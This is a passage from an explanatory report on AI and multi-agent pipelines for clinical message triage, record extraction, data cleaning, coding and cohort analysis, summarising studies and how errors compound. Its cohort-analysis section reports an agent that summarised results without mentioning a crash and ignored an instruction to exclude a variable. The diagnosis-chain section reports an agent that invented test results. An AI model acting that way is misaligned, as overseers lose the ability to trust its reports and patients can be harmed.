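| Share of unread messages with a hazard | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| Hazards missed if clinicians read the same number at random | 22.4 | 10.1 |

Coverage is therefore 27% at best, and about one unread message in 24 still contains a hazard, roughly half the rate in the whole inbox. The tools do little to concentrate hazards in the messages clinicians read, 9% to 10% of which contain one, compared with 8% of all messages.

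The break-even calculation from the invented example applies here too. With the word-frequency classifier, reading the other 271 messages would find 12 more hazards and waste 259 readings, or about 22 wasted readings per hazard. With the two-flag rule, the ratio is about 23. The controller's training weighted a missed hazard 25 times as heavily as a false alarm, and by that weighting clinicians should read every message. But both ratios are close to 25, and the two-flag rule missed only ten hazards in the whole sample, so the true ratio could easily fall on either side of 25.

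Both results are also a little less impressive than they look. The researchers chose the word-frequency threshold on the test messages themselves, so it will probably do worse on new ones. The two-flag rule depends mostly on two tools that each flag 91% of messages. Those two both flag about 1,680 of the 1,756 messages the rule sends to clinicians, and the other eleven tools add about 76 messages and four hazards.

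The physicians agreed with one another about hazards, so poor labels probably don't explain these results. The trained classifiers may have had too little data, since they were fitted on 570 messages, few of which can have been hazardous. The patients averaged four emergency department visits a year, about four times the national rate for adults on Medicaid, so the results can't be assumed to hold for Medicaid patients in general.

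### A much better score in a cancer clinic

Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-based triage of Hematology/Oncology patient messages*, used a language model to classify messages from patients with blood cancers at one Kaiser Permanente centre in Southern California. The model, which the conference abstract does not name, had a few worked examples in its prompt. Its reported sensitivity was 97.6% and its specificity 84.5%. If it did as well on the Medicaid messages, clinicians would read 223 of every 1,000, and the 777 unread ones would contain about two hazards.

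However, the percentages suggest a small test of about 100 messages, because they match 41 of 42 urgent messages found and 49 of 58 non-urgent ones left unflagged. With 42 urgent messages, the true sensitivity could be as low as 88%. That is still far above what any language model achieved on the Medicaid messages, so chance can't explain the gap.

The test messages also differed from a typical inbox. Clinicians labeled a stratified sample, and about 42% of the test messages seem to have been urgent. Over the full period, the model processed 10,683 messages, of which 433 (4%) were labeled urgent. At the test specificity of 84.5%, false alarms alone would have numbered about 1,600. If the model assigned the 433 labels, as the abstract's wording suggests, its specificity was much higher in the ordinary inbox than in the test. Its sensitivity there might also have been higher or lower.

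The task was probably easier too. "Urgent" meant symptoms that a clinician should review within 24 to 48 hours, and nearly all of these patients have a serious illness. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) points out that even a low-grade fever can signal a life-threatening infection in someone on chemotherapy. In a general inbox, the same fever could have many causes. The cancer clinic's messages also included whatever patients sent to the team, presumably with plenty of simple requests, whereas Basu and colleagues had removed the purely administrative messages. Simple requests are easy to classify correctly, which raises specificity.

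The classifier writes its label in the "Topic" column of the clinician's inbox. As long as clinicians still open every message, a miss makes the patient wait longer but does not go undetected. Using the label to decide which messages to leave unopened would require a much larger test on the ordinary mix of messages.

### Sorting by topic and answering the phone

Health systems have had more success deciding who should receive a message. Kaiser Permanente in Northern California did this before large language models were common, using older language software trained on about 20,000 messages that nurses and physicians had labelled. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente uses AI to redirect 'simple' patient messages from physician inboxes*, the system processed 4.7 million messages between April and August 2023. A regional team of medical assistants, pharmacists and doctors resolved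 31.9% of them before they reached the patient's own physician.

People still handled the messages, so that figure does not measure coverage. A medical assistant who opens a refill request and finds a mention of chest pain in the second paragraph can pass it on. Many messages did not receive a single, clear label. About 22% received none, and nearly 30% received two, as the knee patient's message should.

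Duke's endocrinology division uses a language model for similar sorting. Its nurses used to open every message to tell where it belonged. Now, according to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, they see a predicted category first and can handle similar requests together or look for urgent ones. Average turnaround has dropped from about three days to one. The nurses still review the messages. The institute was only beginning a formal evaluation in February 2026, so other changes in the clinic may account for part of the improvement.

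The institute is also working with Epic on automatic routing for scheduling, prior authorisations (insurers' approvals for treatment) and forms. This is a sensible place to begin reducing review, because most such messages are harmless. The dangerous ones only look administrative. Duke would have to sample messages labelled as scheduling and read them in full to estimate how many the system misroutes.

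At the Duke Cancer Institute, a voice agent called Sage, built by Ellipsis Health, speaks with patients before a nurse does. It collects intake information and filters out requests that are not clinical. Yesil reports that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell from 75% to 26%, and that the institute expects to save 7,200 hours of staff time a year. But the agent could miss a low fever that a patient mentions while asking about an appointment. Yesil argues that hospitals should track how accurately the agent escalates calls and what happens to patients.

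### Ranking the inbox

Although the tools in the Medicaid study were weak, messages flagged by more of them were more likely to be hazards. Hazards made up 4% of the messages with no flags or one flag, 6% of those with two or three, 13% of those with four to six, and 25% of those with seven or more. A clinician who began with the messages that had at least four flags would reach 48% of the hazards after reading a quarter of the messages. The flags could therefore help clinicians choose which messages to read first, though they are too unreliable to justify leaving any unread.

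*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller et al., 2026) introduces PMR-Bench, a benchmark for triaging patient messages. A model reads two messages and picks the patient who needs attention sooner. Clinicians disagree about what counts as "urgent", and a label such as "urgent" doesn't rank the messages that share it. Comparing two messages avoids both problems. For an inbox of 30 messages, the model compares all 435 pairs, reading each in both orders because language models can favour whichever message comes first. Messages that win more comparisons rank higher.

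The benchmark has 1,569 messages. Most come from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer questions, 388 come from a US hospital's portal, and clinical experts wrote 60 to resemble the portal messages. For the Reddit and hospital messages, a language model inferred urgency from the clinician's reply on a six-level scale. Advice to go to an emergency department puts a message at level 1, and advice on self-care puts it at level 5. This method takes little effort, but if the clinician underestimated the problem, the message is labelled as less urgent than it was. The test includes only pairs in which one patient was clearly more urgent, so an ordinary inbox would be harder to triage.

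On the hospital messages, the best model was MedGemma-27B, an open medical model that the researchers had trained further on this task. It chose correctly in 77% of all pairs, 72% of pairs at most one level apart, and 92% of pairs at least four levels apart. The last group had only 51 pairs, so the model got about four wrong, but these are the most serious kind of mistake, such as putting a patient who needs self-care ahead of one who needs an emergency department.

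Each message takes part in 29 comparisons, so wrong ones partly cancel out, and the order of the whole inbox matters more than any single comparison. The usual score for a ranked list rewards placing urgent messages near the top but doesn't properly penalise placing one at the very bottom, which Gatto and colleagues call a safety-critical error. They therefore subtract the score the same list would get in reverse, so a random order averages zero. On the hospital inbox, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.52 as released and 0.77 after training on the task.

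Comparing pairs did not always work better than assigning levels. Without extra training, the larger Qwen3-32B scored 0.62 when it gave each hospital message a level and 0.42 when it compared messages in pairs. Each score is rough because it comes from one inbox of about 30 messages. The hospital's secure server could also run only fairly small open models, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

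Ranking is safer than filtering as long as clinicians reach the end of the list. Gatto and colleagues warn that a low-urgency message may stay at the bottom while newer ones arrive above it. A message that the model has ranked too low could therefore go unread. They suggest taking into account how long a message has been in the inbox, which ordinary code could do by moving up anything that has waited too long. Some health systems require a reply within 72 hours whatever the urgency, but that would be too late for the knee patient with a possible clot.

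## Extracting, cleaning and enriching records

Sorting gives a note or message one label, but a patient registry or research dataset needs many values for each person, such as dates, doses, diagnoses and test results. A pipeline pulls these values from the text, converts them to common units, removes duplicates, handles missing values, adds codes and joins the result to other sources. Then a person or an agent decides which patients belong in a study. An unnoticed error in an early step can cause more errors in later ones.

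### Values, dates and units

US hospitals must report cancer cases to registries. Trained registrars read each patient's chart and fill in the required fields, which can take several hours per case. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (2026), Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues tested five language models on this work, using the charts of 5,939 patients at UNC Health in North Carolina, covering seven kinds of cancer. Each model worked alone, so the study did not test a multi-agent pipeline. The best models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, both from 2025. Their F1 was about 0.8 for fields with few possible values, such as tumour grade, and about 0.77 for fields with many, such as the exact site of the tumour.

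Dates were much harder to extract. The best models gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment only about 55% of the time, and came within 30 days about 85% of the time. A three-week error can't be spotted from the date alone. It would matter little when looking for patients diagnosed in a given year, but it could seriously distort a calculation of the time between diagnosis and treatment.

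The test was easier than live work in one respect. The researchers gave the models only reports from 60 days before to 365 days after the diagnosis date in the registry, and a pipeline filling an empty registry would not know that date. When the text left a value unclear, the larger models tended to return nothing, or only a year or month, while two smaller ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 12B, were more likely to guess. A registrar can see a blank field and look for the answer, but nothing flags a wrong guess.

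High average accuracy can hide very low accuracy in individual fields. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* describes a pipeline that fills in trial forms from radiation oncology notes. On test data, the pipeline matched the hospital's database 83.8% of the time. On development data, its accuracy ranged from 98% for the planned start of treatment to 17% for the date of a three-month follow-up assessment. The researchers also found mismatches in about 7.5% of the values staff had entered, so some of the pipeline's apparent errors were probably errors in the database.

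Unit errors can be just as plausible. If an agent records a woman's weight of 110 pounds as 110 kilograms, a check for impossible weights will accept it, and software that calculates a dose from her weight will give 2.2 times the correct dose.

Language models are most useful here for interpreting wording, while ordinary code does the arithmetic. In *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, Lu, Zheng and Han (2026) divide the work this way in a checker for clinical trial tables. They tested it on ten synthetic cancer trial reports, each with 15 planted errors, such as percentages that did not match their counts. When the tables used the expected labels, the code found every error without a language model. After they reworded the labels, the best version without a language model found 59% of the errors, and the version that used ChatGPT 5.2 to interpret the labels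 found 99%. The code had rules for every type of planted error, so the test does not measure how many errors of other types the checker would miss.

### Duplicates, gaps and automatic repair

Some pipelines also try to correct what they find. Vallabhaneni, Berkane and Majumder (2025), in *The AI Committee*, describe one that validates and repairs rows of data collected from web pages. They tested it on public data about disasters, police misconduct and Covid-19 apps, not on clinical records, but a clinical pipeline could use the same design:

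1. One agent rejects rows that are off topic.
2. Other agents classify the layout of the source page and rate the source's reliability.
3. A fact-checking agent compares the row with the page.
4. An "arbiter", which is ordinary code, accepts the row if the page supports it and the source is reliable enough.
5. A repair agent receives each rejected row with the reason for rejection and tries to correct it. An auditor agent checks the correction. Another agent searches the page for rows the original collection missed.
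6. Ordinary code removes duplicates and rows with missing fields, and a last agent discards implausible values.

The duplicate rule compares full dates only with full dates, and months only with months, so it misses duplicates such as "flood, March 2024" and "flood, 14 March 2024". In clinical data, a discharge summary might give the exact date of a heart attack and a later clinic letter only the month. Under the same rule, the patient would appear to have had two heart attacks and could enter a study of people with repeat attacks.

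Dropping rows with missing fields can also distort a clinical dataset, because patients with incomplete records may differ from the rest, for instance by often missing appointments. The alternative is imputation, or filling gaps with estimates. Doctors often order a lactate blood test when they suspect sepsis, so patients without a result tend to have looked well. If an agent fills their gaps with the average measured result, they will appear sicker than they were. Unless the pipeline marks the estimates, nobody can later tell them from real measurements.

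People sometimes have little say in how a pipeline fills gaps in data. *Agentic AI framework for End-to-End Medical Data Inference* (Shimgekar, Vassef and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which seven agents take a dataset from upload to prediction. Users can choose how to prepare a small file, but the system chooses for files above a threshold, such as 50 MB. The researchers acknowledge that they have not formally evaluated the framework.

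The usual tests of cleaning may also miss bad estimates. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Data Cleaning and Feature Engineering* judged cleaned datasets by how well another model could predict deaths in hospital from them. This test has the same weakness as the readmission test of condensed notes.

In the AI Committee's results, automatic repair raised recall but lowered precision. With GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, the full system had a recall of 78.7% and a precision of 92.7%. Without the repair agent, recall fell to 66.7% and precision rose to 95.9%. These scores imply that for every 100 true rows, the system returned about 79 correct and 6 wrong rows with repair, and 67 correct and 3 wrong rows without it. Roughly one in five of the rows that repair added was therefore wrong, even though an auditor agent had checked the repairs. Removing the fact checker, which is central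 to the design, lowered precision by only 0.3 points.

A wrong repair can be worse than the original error because it may overwrite the evidence. Suppose an adult's chart gives a weight of 38 kg. An agent might assume someone swapped the digits and change it to 83 kg. If the patient really is severely underweight, the change removes a warning sign. A reviewer who opens the record later will see an ordinary weight and have no reason to question it.

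A pipeline can prevent this loss by storing each correction beside the original value, with the reason for the change. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (Fadlallah, 2026) proposes reversible scripts that keep the original values. Instead of repairing a value, the agent can also flag it, preserve it, reject a proposed repair or send the case to a person.

Fadlallah tested several versions on financial, clinical and environmental data with planted errors. Ordinary profiling code, which looks for problems such as odd formats and outliers, detected the errors with an F1 of 0.561. The best agent version, which used the small open model gpt-oss-20b, reached 0.421. This version was also the most cautious, and it made no unsafe changes but no direct repairs either. The versions without the extra caution also made no unsafe changes, so the test can't show that the caution prevented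 any harm.

### Assigning codes

Hospitals translate diagnoses into codes for billing and statistics. The US catalogue, ICD-10-CM, has more than 70,000 codes. When a patient falls at home and breaks a hip, the coder may need one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place. If an agent assigns only the fracture code, every code in the record is correct, but a count of falls at home will miss this patient.

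Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, found that one kind of pipeline makes this mistake almost every time. They compared three systems on hospital discharge summaries that professional coders had coded. The systems were a conventional classifier trained on past records, an agent workflow called CodeSeeker with a fixed order of steps, and a free-form agent that could search the official coding manuals in any order. Both agent systems used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026. The table shows F1 by how common the codes were in the classifier's training data.

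| Codes | Trained classifier | Fixed workflow | Free-form agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types, rare | 0.227 | 0.560 | 0.354 |
| All types, uncommon | 0.471 | 0.483 | 0.425 |
| All types, common | 0.656 | 0.607 | 0.577 |
| Injuries and their causes, rare | 0.256 | 0.010 | 0.276 |
| Injuries and their causes, uncommon | 0.375 | 0.027 | 0.363 |
| Injuries and their causes, common | 0.435 | 0.013 | 0.280 |

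The fixed workflow was the best system for rare codes overall but was nearly useless for injuries. Yock and colleagues attribute the poor injury results to its fixed retrieval, which could not retrieve the paired codes for cause and place. A hospital that looked only at the overall scores would not notice the problem.

The free-form agent also missed many injury codes, mostly because they never appeared in its searches. This was true of 66% to 86% of the missed codes, depending on the type of code. A checking agent that reviewed only the codes on the list could not have found these codes.

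Wrong codes had a different cause. When the free-form agent used Claude, only 56% of the codes it submitted were in the reference set. Across the models tested, agents had looked up and verified 74% to 95% of the wrong codes before submitting them. The lookup confirms that a code exists and lists the rules for using it, but not that the patient had the condition. Some codes counted as wrong may have been right, since the hospital's coding contains errors.

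### Joining sources

A hospital may store X-rays, heart tracings and admissions in separate tables. Two records can belong to the same patient but different hospital stays, so matching the patient number is not enough to link them correctly. If an agent attaches one chest X-ray to several admissions, a pneumonia from one stay will appear in the others, and a study of pneumonia will count it more than once.

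In *ClinLens*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 126 tasks that require such joins followed by an analysis. They chose tasks that earlier agents had found difficult, so the scores don't represent ordinary work. The strongest agent, GPT-5.6-Sol in the coding tool Codex, scored 86.4% for completing the run and submitting an acceptable file, 54.0% for getting the right answer, and 29.4% for passing every check on both the answer and the supporting work. Of its 68 right answers, 31 came with work that failed at least one check.

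The researchers traced the failures of ten weaker set-ups, which used GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of 1,010 attempts at tasks other than prediction, 899 used the right patient, but only 59 also used the right hospital stays or examinations. These attempts produced 55 right answers, all based on the wrong set of events. Some may have been right by chance, and in others the mistake may not have affected the answer. Across all tasks, including prediction, only 83 of the ten set-ups' 194 right answers passed every check.

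Adding agents can increase how many tasks get finished without increasing how many are done correctly. In *MedAgentBoard*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) gave 100 analysis questions about two hospital datasets to DeepSeek-V3, a model since replaced, and to three multi-agent frameworks built on it. The best results were 11 of 13 correct for extracting and summarising data and 5 of 12 for building a predictive model.

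In one set of 12 tasks, the systems had to produce charts from a US hospital's data. The single model produced no chart for five tasks, charts with anomalous numbers for three, and correct charts for two. The multi-agent framework OpenManus failed to produce a chart only once, but five of its charts had anomalous numbers and only two were correct. A chart with wrong numbers may end up in a report because the error is less obvious than a missing chart. OpenManus did better than the single model at predictive modelling on the other dataset, getting 5 of 12 tasks right compared with one.

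### Defining a cohort: 27 runs on one dataset

A cohort is the set of patients who meet a study's entry rules. Small details of the code affect who is included. If the rule is "70 or more" and the code checks for "more than 70", the program runs normally but leaves out everyone at exactly 70.

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of this kind in repeated runs. The researchers, from Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London, tested a single agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on data from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for wet macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The original study's code was public, so they could compare the agent's work with it line by line. The test used a research dataset that people had already cleaned, not a live pipeline, and raw hospital data would probably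 be harder.

The agent worked in three modes. Chat is an ordinary conversation, in Code the agent writes and runs programs on the user's computer, and in Cowork it has the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. The agent was also given three levels of instruction. At the first, it received only the data and had to propose research questions. At the second, it received definitions of three outcomes, then wrote and carried out its own analysis plan. At the third, it received a finished plan. Each combination of mode and level ran three times in separate sessions, making 27 runs.

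Two graders gave the 18 research questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty, though the dataset lacked the variables needed to answer some of the most original ones.

The agent chose the right statistical methods in all nine plans it wrote at the second level, but the code often did not follow them. The table shows the agent's results for the first outcome, how long eyes took to reach good vision (70 letters on a standard chart). The hazard ratio describes how much faster eyes reached good vision for every five letters of better starting vision.

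| Run | Plan | Eyes included | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published study | | 5,978 | 1.434 |
| Chat 1 | Most precise | 5,794 | Crashed |
| Chat 2 and 3 | Vague or partial on injection counts | 5,794 | 1.44 |
| Code 1, 2 and 3 | Nearly identical, with the same gaps | 5,794 | 1.44 |
| Cowork 1 | Least specific | 5,978 | 1.427 |
| Cowork 2 | Most detailed | 5,978 | 1.329 |
| Cowork 3 | Moderate | 5,794 | 1.427 |

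A strict inequality excluded the same 184 eyes, 3% of the cohort, from all six Chat and Code runs. One Cowork run ended up with the same smaller cohort. The loss was not apparent from the main results, because the median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, and the runs with missing eyes came as close to the published hazard ratio as the best run that kept them. But if a clinic used the same code to list patients due for follow-up, the list would omit everyone exactly at the cutoff.

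The two best plans led to the worst code. One plan specified that starting vision should enter the model in steps of five letters, but the code treated it as a set of categories and crashed. The agent then wrote a summary from a corrected rerun without mentioning the crash. The other plan excluded the number of injections from the model, but the code included it and the hazard ratio was too low. Nine runs are too few to show that good plans generally lead to bad code, but they show that reviewing a plan is not enough to verify the analysis.

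Five runs also reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 because they measured vision per letter. That equals about 1.44 per five letters, the value in the table. A reader who expected the usual five-letter scale would think starting vision mattered far less than it does.

Repeating a run does not expose an error that every run makes. Someone who ran the agent three times in Code mode would have got 5,794 eyes each time and might have taken the agreement as confirmation. A majority vote across all nine runs would also have chosen the wrong cohort, by seven to two. The two Cowork runs that disagreed were a useful warning only to someone who asked why they differed. Claude could give the published figure of 5,978 in separate sessions without the data, but this knowledge did not prevent the runs from reporting 5,794.

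Giving the agent a finished plan with explicit boundaries largely solved the cohort problem. One of the nine runs at this level failed completely, and seven of the other eight included the right 5,978 eyes. But all eight made a new error by including the number of injections in the model, even though the agent had been told to leave it out and why. The hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26 in four of these runs and stayed close to the published value in the other four.

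The remaining Cowork run produced the most misleading result. It used Python instead of R, the language of the published analysis, and split the follow-up period into too many intervals, so the data had 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The extra intervals raised the concordance from 0.749 to 0.867. Concordance measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two eyes will reach the outcome first (0.5 is no better than guessing). The program gave no warning, and the higher figure made the model look better. The same run also reversed the direction of another result, and its summary confidently described the finding as a paradox.

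The agent did not test the assumptions behind its statistical model in any of the 27 runs. When the researchers later asked for such tests, it did them in 17 of 18 runs. The tests showed that the published analysis had violated an assumption, so matching it did not guarantee a sound result.

Wu and colleagues recommend that experts compare the model's formula with the plan and check the cohort's boundaries and the number of rows. They warn that checking code line by line uses up much of the time the agent saves. The row count would have exposed the inflated concordance, but only because a published analysis gave the correct number. In a new study, a second analyst would have to work out the correct number independently.

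## How errors grow along a chain of agents

A hospital that tests one task learns only how well that step works. In a pipeline, the coding agent works from whatever the extraction agent passed on, so the accuracy of the finished record depends on every step.

### Multiplying the steps

The simplest model of a chain makes three assumptions. Each step handles a record correctly with probability 1 − e, failing at one step makes a record neither more nor less likely to fail at another, and no step corrects an earlier mistake. A record then comes out right only if every step gets it right, and the probabilities multiply:

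P(record right) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

If all n steps have the same error rate e, the chance that a record is still right at the end is (1 − e)ⁿ. For example, when 10,000 records pass through five steps that are each 98% accurate, 9,800 are right after the first step, 9,604 after the second, 9,412 after the third, 9,224 after the fourth and 9,039 after the fifth. The chain is therefore about 90.4% accurate and produces 961 wrong records, compared with 200 for a single step.

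| Accuracy of each step | Wrong per 10,000, 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,426 | 2,262 | 4,013 |
| 98% | 588 | 961 | 1,829 |
| 99% | 297 | 490 | 956 |
| 99.8% | 60 | 100 | 198 |

When errors are rare, the error rate of the whole chain is nearly the sum of the error rates of its steps, so five steps with a 2% error rate each leave errors in a little under 10% of records. For 99% of records to be right after five steps, each step has to be right about 99.8% of the time.

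### Some records are hard for every step

Errors at different steps are rarely independent. A chart that gives two different dates for the same operation will cause trouble at extraction, validation and coding. The chain would produce 200 wrong records if the same 200 failed at all five steps, and 1,000 if no record failed twice. If no errors are corrected along the way, the true number must lie between these, and the 961 calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case.

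Suppose 5% of 10,000 records are hard, and each of five steps fails on 21% of the hard records and 1% of the rest. Each step is still 98% accurate on average, but the chain gets 812 records wrong, compared with 961 if all records were equally hard. Of the 812, 346 are among the 500 hard records. The errors are therefore concentrated in one group of patients, probably those with long and complicated charts, which could bias a study that uses the data.

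When errors overlap, assuming independence makes a chain of steps look less reliable than it is, but makes a series of checks look more reliable. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong numbers in a chain of four agents that analysed company accounts, with a fixed check at each of the three handoffs. The checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors, respectively. If the checks had been independent, 10.6% of the errors would have got past all three. In fact 23.1% did, because the second and third checks caught almost nothing that the first had missed. Such overlap also matters when agents check one another.

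### What the next agent does with a mistake

An agent that receives a wrong answer may pass it on or correct it. It may also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate outcome. To add correction to the model, let c be the probability that a step fixes an error it receives, and let wₖ be the share of records that are wrong after step k:

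wₖ = wₖ₋₁ × (1 − c) + (1 − wₖ₋₁) × e

If c is zero, this is the original model. If e is 2% and every later step corrects half the errors it receives, only 375 of the 10,000 records are wrong after five steps. As the chain gets longer, the share of wrong records levels off at e / (e + c), or 3.8%.

Real agents probably correct less than that. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a single handoff in which the second agent had all the evidence it needed to answer by itself. The tasks were general questions and database queries, not clinical ones. In one set, a second copy of GPT-4o-mini received 92 wrong database queries written by the first, each with a description of the database. It produced the right query 6 times, so c was about 7%. Without seeing the wrong queries, it would have got 17 right.

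Across five test sets and five receiving models, some from 2026, agents abandoned 11.1% of the answers they had got right alone after seeing another agent's message. In 77 of the 82 changes examined, the second agent had copied the first one's specific mistake. It often cited the correct evidence but still gave the wrong answer. Neither having the agent answer before it saw the message nor telling it to put the evidence first solved the problem. Hiding the messages isn't a general solution either, because when the first agent was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points on the test sets where this was tried.

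Correction is harder still if the second agent can't see the source. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, each agent saw only the text from the agent before it. A wrong cost figure became a wrong percentage change, then a sentence about rising costs, and then part of a report that the last agent approved as well reasoned. Without the source documents, GPT-4o found 72% of the planted errors in the first agent's output and 51% in the last agent's. Part of that fall may be harmless, because errors can drop out of the text. In a second version of the pipeline, run on Gemini 2.5 Flash without error checks, only 61% of the planted errors were still in the final report.

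One error can also cause others in the same record. If the extraction agent dates the knee patient's operation a month too early, the pipeline will record that she finished her 12 days of apixaban weeks ago and that her swollen calf has little to do with surgery. It may then label her message as low urgency. The model above would still count this as one wrong record, although four of its entries are wrong, and nobody could spot the wrong date from the urgency label alone.

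*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) tested a system that looks for conflicts between what patients say and what their charts contain. The detector found 84.4% of the conflicts when it received accurate information, but only 70.8% when an earlier step extracted that information from conversations. With the extraction step, it missed 39 conflicts that it had found with accurate information, and found 6 that it had missed. Ten of the 39 were critical to safety. In one of these, the extraction step had merged a remark about taking a medicine into a general note on lifestyle, omitting the drug's name.

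Extraction was also the main source of errors in *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*. In 300 charts, extraction failures caused 22 missed events and invented doses caused 6 false alarms, while the reasoning that followed caused few errors.

These results suggest checking early. In Singh and Pawar's test, 16% of the planted errors reached the final report when a check followed each agent, compared with 58% when there was one check at the end. But the comparison overstates the effect of timing alone, because the early checks could pass corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only report the errors it found.

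### A team of the best agents

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) tested whether choosing the best agent for each step produces the best chain. The study used the records of 2,400 real emergency patients with abdominal pain. All had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The agents made diagnoses from past records, so the study tests a chain of agents but not a live data pipeline.

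The work had three steps. One agent requested examinations, blood tests and scans, and a separate model fetched the results from the record. A second agent labelled each blood result high, normal or low. A third ranked the possible diagnoses. The researchers set aside 20 cases to design the prompts. Eight models then each did all three steps alone on another 1,190 cases, and the researchers chose the top scorer for each step: GPT-4o to gather information, GPT-4.1 to interpret it and Gemini 2.0 Flash to diagnose. They compared this team with 25 other teams and the eight single agents on the remaining 1,190 cases.

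The team built from the best components got 67.7% of diagnoses right, compared with 77.4% for the top team and 75.6% for the best single agent. It outscored 20 of the 25 other teams on gathering information and 19 on interpretation, but only two on diagnosis.

The best-components team's diagnosing agent tried to order tests, which wasn't its job, and made up results in 165 cases (13.9%). The top team made up results in 5 cases. The best-components team got 174 cases wrong that the top team got right. Of these, 81 involved invented results and 63 involved too little information.

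Bedi and colleagues suggest that different models have different "communication styles", so information gets lost or misread in handovers between them. Their results give stronger evidence that the problem lies with the agent that gathered the information. In this selection of their teams, coverage is the share of the recommended kinds of examination, blood test and scan that this agent requested.

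| Gathers | Interprets | Diagnoses | Coverage | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 0.71 | 77.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.71 | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 71.0% |
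| GPT-4o (best components) | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.46 | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.45 | 67.4% |

Replacing only the gatherer, GPT-4o, with Claude or Llama raised accuracy by about five points. Both resulting teams combine models from three developers, while the best-components team has two models from OpenAI, so mixing developers can't fully explain its lower accuracy. The six teams with three different models had a lower median accuracy than the rest (71.2%, compared with 74% to 75%), but four of them used GPT-4o to gather information, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

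The researchers chose GPT-4o for the gathering role because it scored best on coverage divided by the number of tests requested, a measure that favors agents that request few tests. They also required coverage above 0.5. GPT-4o had 0.64 when they selected it, but only 0.46 in the team. The components were called "excellent" partly because of a score that had no correlation with diagnostic accuracy across all the systems.

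Gemini's score had a different problem. Gemini was chosen as the diagnosing agent based on runs where it could request tests itself, but in the team it had to work with what GPT-4o had gathered. An agent's error rate can change from one chain to another, although the multiplication model assumes it is fixed.

GPT-4o and Gemini may still work poorly together. When GPT-4o gathered the information, teams with Llama, Claude or GPT-4o as the diagnosing agent scored roughly three to four points higher than the team with Gemini. Missing information can't explain all the invented results, since the researchers classed only 84 cases as short of information. But no experiment changed the format of the messages while keeping the models the same, so the explanation based on communication styles is still a conjecture. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

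### One worker for each task

*Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the reverse. The study tested two designs on batches of 5 to 80 unrelated tasks of three kinds: finding research abstracts, extracting fields from discharge notes and calculating doses. In one design, a single agent received the whole batch. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker with one tool, then collected the answers. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing.

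| Design | 5 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One worker per task, average of four models | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| One agent for the batch, average of four models | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| One worker per task, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 91.4% |
| One agent for the batch, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 33.9% |

With 80 tasks, the single GPT-4.1-mini agent also processed 65 times as much text as the team and took nearly three times as long. With five tasks, the team took about three times as long as the single agent.

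The other models were GPT-4.1-nano, Llama 2 70B and Qwen3 8B. Many of the large single-agent batches returned no usable output with Llama and Qwen. These failures account for some of the collapse in the average, and staff would notice them at once, unlike a wrong dose. GPT-4.1-mini's fall to 33.9% is better evidence that a crowded prompt makes a working agent less accurate.

The study did not test the obvious alternative of using a few lines of ordinary code to give the same agent one task at a time, which would keep each prompt short without an orchestrator. So the result shows that putting 80 unrelated tasks in one prompt is a bad idea, but not that a team of agents does better than one agent working through a list. In Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, the senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, says the future of healthcare AI is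 a coordinated team of focused agents, a claim that goes well beyond this evidence. The workload was simulated, and the researchers plan to test the design in clinics next.

The 25-point fall in the multi-agent average is also odd, since each worker still received only one task. Klang and colleagues link the decline to the smaller models. The orchestrator may be the cause, because it was the only part that handled the whole list.

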